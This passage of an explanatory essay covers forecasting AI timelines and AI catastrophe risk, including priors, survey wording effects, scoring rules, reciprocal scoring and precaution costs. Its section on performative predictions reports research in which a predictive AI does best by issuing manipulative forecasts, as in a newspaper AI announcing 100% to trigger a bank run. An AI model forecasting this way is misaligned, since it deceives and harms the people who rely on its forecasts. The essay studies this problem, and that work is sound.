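Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, instead changes the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is f, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

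1 / (1/f + n),

and the chance of success in the next m trials is m/(1/f + n + m − 1). Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. In terms of imaginary observations, Davidson adds one success and 1/f − 1 failures. The method assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and the only evidence about AI that it uses is how much effort has failed so far.

Davidson chose f from rough reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields were trying to build, developments that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. For yearly trials, his central value was 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The table applies the formula at two dates.

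| Chance on first trial (f) | AGI by end of 2036, forecast at end of 2020 | Same, forecast at end of 2026 if AGI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 19.5% | 12.2% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

He also counted trials by the amount of research and computing power instead of by years. Both were growing quickly, so this placed more trials in the near future and raised the estimates. Combining the approaches, he gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. The 8% forecast will have a Brier loss of 0.846 and a log loss of 2.53 if AGI arrives by then, or 0.006 and 0.083 if it doesn't.

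AGI in Davidson's sense, a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human, has not arrived, so the yearly version of the formula makes it less likely by 2036 than it seemed in 2021. Researchers who follow the field closely have moved in the opposite direction. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The formula doesn't account for partial progress, because a year in which AI solves a Millennium problem counts as a failure, the same as a year in which nothing happens. One of Davidson's reference classes is also out of date. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so the time conjectures took to resolve in the past is a poor guide to the next few years.

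Such priors still have some use. They were designed for someone who has set aside detailed evidence about AI, and they are a better starting point than 1/2 for any single year. But a forecaster who has that evidence shouldn't report them unchanged.

### How the wording changes the answer

Expert surveys may not provide the missing prior, because nearly equivalent questions can produce very different answers. In the AI Impacts surveys, some respondents estimate the year by which an event has a fixed probability, and others estimate its probability by a fixed year. In the 2016 survey, the first group's median answer was 40 years for a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The second group's median probability for such machines within 40 years was only 30%.

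The habit of saying "fifty-fifty" can't explain this gap, since it would have pushed the second answer towards 50%. Anyone who used the survey as a prior would have to choose between the two figures. If such machines arrive within 40 years, the 30% forecast will have a Brier loss of 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) combined forecasts from 2,778 respondents and found a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For machines that could fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart. The previous year's survey also had a large gap, with dates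 of 2060 and 2164. Its questions were nearly identical, so a change of wording is unlikely to explain why the 2023 dates were earlier.

Respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts turn these into a probability for a particular year by fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves, and that both steps require judgment. The median date for AI solving a major mathematics problem is 2054. This implies about a 4.5% chance by the end of 2026 if the chance is the same every year, and less if it starts low and rises. The log loss is 3.1 in the first case and higher in the second.

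The wording of a forecasting question is easily lost when the results are reported. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts were actually asked what share of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a rapid-progress scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now includes a correction. An answer of 23% amounts to a 23% chance of rapid progress if the expert sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose that scenario, but not if the expert is sure that about a quarter of the panel will.

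### When to leave 50%

A forecaster doesn't need an exact prior to do better than the minimax credence of 0.5. Under Brier loss, a report of q has a lower expected loss than 0.5 whenever the true chance is closer to q than to 0.5. Under log loss, the true chance must be below a lower threshold for a forecast under 0.5 to do better. For a series of questions, the same thresholds apply to the share of events that happen.

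| Report (q) | Beats 0.5 under Brier loss if the chance is below | Beats 0.5 under log loss if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.5% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 21.8% |
| 8% | 29% | 25.0% |
| 20% | 35% | 33.9% |

A reference class therefore justifies reporting 5% if it gives good reason to think that fewer than about one in five such events happen. This is often easy to establish. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Forecasts from four platforms generally matched how often events happened, with some systematic bias in highly consequential areas. On an ordinary question, a forecaster with access to such a platform has little reason to stay at 50%. For AI, the reference class has to come from recent years, because a frequency from a period of slower progress may no longer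 apply.

Trends help in a similar way. In the tournament, even the participants' median forecasts did not clearly beat simple trend extrapolation, but trends can speed up. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave about a 20% chance of more than 40. Within two months, a new model had raised the estimate of the current length from about 5 hours to about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her forecast was much too low. Her 20% would still have a lower expected Brier loss than a report of 0.5 unless the true chance of passing 40 hours was above 35%. A trend is most useful for thresholds far above or below the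 trend line, since a forecast for a threshold on the line should be close to 50%.

A trend also supports a confident forecast only if the question is about the same measure as the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A benchmark trend can therefore justify a confident forecast about next year's benchmark score without justifying one about how much research AI will do on its own.

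AGI arrival dates are harder to forecast because the methods disagree so much, and even the definitions differ. LEAP counts AI as AGI if it outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a human, and its median date is 2050. The *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. Suppose a forecaster can rule out neither Davidson's yearly prior, which now gives about a 3% chance of AGI by 2036, nor a model in which automated AI research soon leads to AGI, which gives 90%. Because this range includes 50%, minimizing worst-case expected loss under either scoring rule gives a forecast of 50%. Minimizing worst-case Brier regret gives 46.5%, the midpoint of the range. To justify a forecast far from these numbers, the forecaster would need a reason to reject one of the two models.

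## Forecasting AI catastrophe

Forecasters who underestimated AI's future benchmark scores in a 2022 tournament learned of their mistake within three years. They also forecast whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. There is no base rate for human extinction because nothing like it has happened before, and if it does happen, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

### Published estimates

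The tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.1% and 12%.

AI researchers gave higher figures in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. One question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. AI Impacts put this version of the question to a random subset of respondents. According to its *FAQ*, nearly everyone who took the survey answered some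 question that mentioned extinction, so the figures don't come from a small group of worried researchers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also put a similar question to the audience of a talk at Harvard, whose median answer fell in the 40–60% band. People who chose to attend such a talk were probably more worried than most. The band includes the minimax credence of 50%, so some respondents may have chosen it to indicate that they had no idea.

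*Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (International Business Times, July 2026) reported on a survey of 272 experts by MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as catastrophic, even if nobody died.

| Group | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
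| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% (median) |
| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 3% (mean) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% (median) |
| Experts, 2026 | AI with dangerous capabilities causes catastrophic harm within five years | 21.5% |
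| Harvard audience | Similar to the AI researchers' question | 40–60% (median) |

The Metaculus figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Individual estimates vary even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade.

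Differences in wording explain part of this spread. In one Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Few of these respondents can have had a definite credence before they were asked.

Experts also disagree when the wording is the same. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. This might mean that learning about the risks makes people worry, or that worried people read more about them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people concerned about AI and skeptics debated at length and remained about 20 percentage points apart on existential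 catastrophe by 2100. They were closer on whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years, with a median of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the timing and severity of the harm.

### What a score can detect

Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%. The table shows how much worse each report scores, on average, than an honest report of 1%.

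| Report | Extra expected Brier loss | Extra expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.38% | 0.000038 | 0.0035 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.0092 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 0.240 | 0.637 |

If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster who reports 0.1% understates it tenfold but incurs almost no extra Brier loss. Log loss penalizes this mistake more heavily. Under both rules, 50% is by far the worst report in the table, and its extra Brier loss is about 3,000 times that of 0.1%.

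Luck can easily hide small differences in score. Over many independent events that each have a 1% chance, a forecaster who reports 1% should do better than one who reports 0.1%, but the expected lead under Brier loss reaches twice its standard error only after about 2,000 questions. Log loss makes the lead 174 times larger but also more variable, so about 1,070 questions are still necessary, and nobody will ever have a record of that many independent questions about human extinction.

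On a single question about catastrophe, the lower forecast usually has the lower loss. If the true chance is 1%, there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe occurs and a forecast of 0.1% has a lower loss than a forecast of 1%. Reaching 2100 safely would do little to settle the tournament's main disagreement. Someone who thought the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% equally plausible should then favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.027 to 1, because the two forecasts gave survival similar probabilities, 99.62% and 97%. Survival would be strong evidence only against very high estimates such as Yampolskiy's.

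One substitute is to trust the long-term forecasts of people who forecast shorter-term questions well. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with the tournament's 38 resolved questions. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the results give no reason to prefer the low estimates or the high ones.

### When nobody pays after a catastrophe

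A forecaster with credence p who reports q expects a Brier loss of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². If nobody collects or pays anything after a catastrophe, the first term disappears and leaves

(1 − p)q².

The expected loss is lowest at q = 0 unless the forecaster is certain of catastrophe. The same is true of log loss, since the only remaining penalty is −ln(1 − q). A forecaster without a prior who minimizes worst-case loss should also report 0, because the loss is now 0 if the catastrophe happens and q² if it doesn't. Reporting 50% was minimax only because both outcomes carried a penalty.

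*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that on each of four extinction questions in the tournament, between five and ten people, most of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Some may have thought extinction was impossible, or rounded a tiny probability down. In principle, answering zero risks an infinite log loss, but no forecaster expects to incur it.

A partial loss of value has a similar effect, as with the volcanologist paid in a local currency. If money keeps a fraction s of its value after the catastrophe, the best report under Brier loss for a forecaster with credence p is sp/(sp + 1 − p). For a credence of 10%, the best report is 5.3% if s is one half and 1.1% if s is one tenth.

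An organizer can restore the incentive by collecting part of the penalty in advance:

1. When the forecaster reports q, they pay (1 − q)² immediately.
2. If the date passes without a catastrophe, they pay a further 2q − 1, which is a refund if q is below one half.
3. Their total loss is therefore (1 − q)² if the catastrophe happens and q² if it doesn't, as under the ordinary Brier rule.

Someone who reports 1% pays 0.9801 now and gets back 0.98 later. This could work for a question about next year, but for a question about 2100 the refund comes too late. If a forecaster with credence p values a future refund at a fraction d of its face value, their best report is 1 − d(1 − p). With d = 0.9, a credence of 1% leads to a report of 10.9%. Someone who expects to be dead by 2100 and doesn't care about their heirs would report 100%. The organizer can correct for this by paying interest, but only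 if every forecaster discounts the future at the same known rate and cares about the refund at all.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying forecasters without waiting for the outcome. They divide people with good forecasting records into two teams and reward each person for being close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, each person's best strategy is to look for it too.

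The first experiment used questions whose answers could later be checked, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. It compared people rewarded for accuracy, people rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters, and people rewarded for neither. The table shows errors relative to the third group's average, so lower is better.

| Group | Number of people | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full range of forecasts |
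|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, Brier scoring | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against the real outcome. It did slightly worse when people also had to say how uncertain they were (p = 0.03), which is the harder part of forecasting a rare catastrophe.

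In the second experiment, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams could not communicate with each other, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Their median forecasts of total deaths were too low. The forecast for 2020, made in August, was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. The forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes had not.

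Karger and colleagues recognise that people might agree on a poor answer. In their example, three people forecast how many people will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If one person is known to work hard and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same number, 500 million is the only equilibrium.

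That last condition is doubtful for AI catastrophe, because people who studied the question together stayed 20 percentage points apart. If studying the question doesn't lead forecasters to a common answer, they have to find one some other way. A group with no evidence could settle on 50%, or on 5% because a well-known survey reported it. Either number would earn everyone the full reward, and an outsider might mistake two teams' agreement for knowledge. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly describes the accurate answer as the natural meeting point only if forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy.

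A well-known estimate can lead forecasters to give little weight to their own evidence. Karger and colleagues use a model in which people do independent research and have no shared information, and everyone does best to report their own findings. We can add a published estimate that is as reliable as one person's research. Let w be how much forecasters care about matching each other, and 1 − w how much they care about the truth. In the solution to this extended model, each person gives their own research a weight of (1 − w)/(2 − w) and the published estimate the rest. If they care only about the truth, the weight on their own research is 50%. It falls to 9% at w = 0.9 and approaches zero as w approaches 1.

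Large teams that share information reduce the problem. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But sharing helps only if relevant information exists. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that even modest improvements in forecasts of the next one to five years could save many lives. The case for the method is strongest over that period, when forecasters can check some of their reasoning against events.

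A prediction market can have the same weakness. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is a market on whether the median AI researcher in the next survey will give such outcomes more than a 5% chance. Traders put the probability of that survey result at 69%. They are forecasting what researchers will say, and the market will pay out according to the survey even if all the researchers are wrong.

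### Forecasts that change the outcome

Strict propriety assumes that a forecast doesn't affect what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in his 1956 paper. A prominent warning about AI could violate the assumption by leading governments to take precautions or by convincing rival companies to hurry.

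Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that can change the chance of the event they predict. They are partly concerned with proposals to build AI systems that only make predictions, which might seem safer than systems that act. Let f(q) be the chance of the event after the forecaster announces q. They call an announcement honest if f(q) = q, meaning that the forecast is still correct after people react to it.

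The expected Brier loss is now f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q². Setting its slope to zero shows that, if the best report is strictly between 0 and 1,

q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − ½),

where f′(q) is how strongly the chance responds to a small change in the report. The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the best report is one half.

| How the forecast affects the chance | Honest report | Best report under Brier loss | Chance after the best report |
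|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings prompt precautions: f(q) = 0.3 − 0.2q | 25% | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Warnings speed up a race: f(q) = 0.2 + 0.2q | 25% | 16.7% | 23.3% |

The forecaster exaggerates the danger in one case and understates it in the other. Both reports make the event less likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict because the event's chance is already below one half. The public might welcome the lower risk, but when a disaster is more likely than not, the same incentive to make the outcome predictable favours making the disaster even more likely.

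Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct after that reaction. But under their formula for the readers' reaction, announcing 100% gives the lowest expected Brier loss. It raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, so the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest announcement of 10%.

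In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs rules that discourage it in a model with audits. For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some scoring rules keep the error as small as the designer wants if the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules are impractical because they make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. No rule can keep the error that small when there are three or more outcomes. A more promising approach is to train an AI system to predict each outcome as if its forecast had no effect, and to repeat the training as people react. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a forecast that stays correct after people have seen it.

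A report of 50% has a Brier loss of 0.25 however readers respond to it, so the minimax guarantee still holds. But the guarantee covers only the forecaster's score. In the bank example, announcing 50% leads to a 47.6% chance of a run, while announcing 10% would lead to a 10% chance.

### Paying for a precaution

Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L. A decision maker who knows that the chance of catastrophe is p should take the precaution if C is less than pL, that is, if p is above C/L. If C is 10 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 1%.

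A 50% forecast would justify paying up to 500. That makes sense if someone has good evidence that the chance is one half, but a minimax report of 50% has nothing to do with the costs of the precaution. The decision maker can instead apply a worst-case rule directly to those costs:

- Without the precaution, the worst loss is L. With it, the loss is always C. Minimizing worst-case loss therefore means paying whenever C is less than L.
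- Skipping the precaution causes a regret of L − C if the catastrophe happens. Paying causes a regret of C if it would not have happened. Minimizing worst-case regret means paying if C is less than L/2.

If the decision maker trusts a range of probabilities, the same rules apply to expected losses over that range. The table uses the range between the tournament's two medians, with L = 1,000.

| Basis for the decision | Highest cost worth paying |
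|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 0.38% | 3.8 |
| Worst-case regret, 0.38% to 3% | 16.9 |
| AI experts' median, 3% | 30 |
| Worst-case loss, 0.38% to 3% | 30 |
| Forecast of 50% | 500 |
| Worst-case regret, any chance possible | 500 |
| Worst-case loss, any chance possible | 1,000 |

Treating an uninformed 50% as a real chance therefore leads to the same decision as minimizing worst-case regret with no evidence. This caution is defensible for a single danger but works badly as a general policy. Someone who gave each of ten unrelated catastrophes a 50% chance would think there was less than a 0.1% chance of avoiding them all. They would also be willing to spend half the potential loss to prevent each one, however far-fetched.

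Worst-case reasoning also stops favouring precaution if the precaution has serious risks of its own. A long pause in AI development might delay medical treatments that would save many lives. *The Economics of p(doom)* weighs the risk of extinction against faster economic growth to find the highest probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for that growth. Forecasters then need only judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

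*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 report by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61% of the national security practitioners surveyed put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Comparing the two numbers gives a decision maker more information than the probability alone. But respondents may have chosen both numbers with little evidence, and asking for a threshold doesn't solve that.

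### Ranges and best guesses

A decision maker could ask forecasters for a range instead of a single number. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at "0.50496847". Most people would find this silly, because nobody has evidence to justify so many digits. If so, they already accept that beliefs can be imprecise, and the only question is how imprecise they should be on each topic. Clifton thinks our beliefs about how our actions affect the whole cosmos could be severely imprecise.

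DiGiovanni (2025) develops this position in *Should you go with your best guess?*, building on work with Clifton. A person asked which of two outcomes is more likely might be unable to say "the first", "the second" or "exactly equal". DiGiovanni argues that this indeterminacy could leave us clueless about how our decisions affect the distant future.

A small change in price can show whether a decision maker values two options equally or has no determinate preference between them. Suppose their credence in catastrophe is exactly 1%, and a precaution costs 10 to prevent a loss of 1,000. They should be indifferent to buying it, and a discount of one cent should make them buy. If the discount would not settle the matter, their credence is not exactly 1%, and a range of 0.38% to 3% describes it better. At every credence in this range, the precaution is worthwhile at a cost of 2 and too expensive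 at 100. At 10, or one cent less, the range leaves the choice open.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if AGI arrives by 2036 and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one of them, since the first is favourable if the probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. But someone whose probability ranges from 3% to 90% could refuse each bet because it might be unfavourable, and so give up a guaranteed profit.

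A defender of ranges can reply that the person should consider both bets together and accept the pair. This reply works if the person knows that both bets will be offered. AI policymakers often don't know which choices they will face next, so the objection partly holds in practice.

Ranges also don't remove arbitrariness, since an upper end of exactly 3% can be as hard to justify as a best guess of exactly 1%. No scoring rule can guarantee that everyone reports their range honestly. A best guess at least produces a decision in every case, and a forecaster can revise it by ordinary conditioning.

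A forecaster can reasonably give both a best guess and a range for the probability of AI catastrophe. The best guess allows a decision when there is no time to learn more, and the range shows whether further research could change that decision. If a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 1,000, research is worth considering for someone whose range is 0.38% to 3%, because the answer could fall on either side of the 1% threshold for buying it. If the precaution costs 400, the threshold is 40%, and someone with a best guess of 50% and a range of 40% to 60% should buy it now. Someone whose best guess is 50% only because their range is 0% to 100% has much more reason to investigate first.
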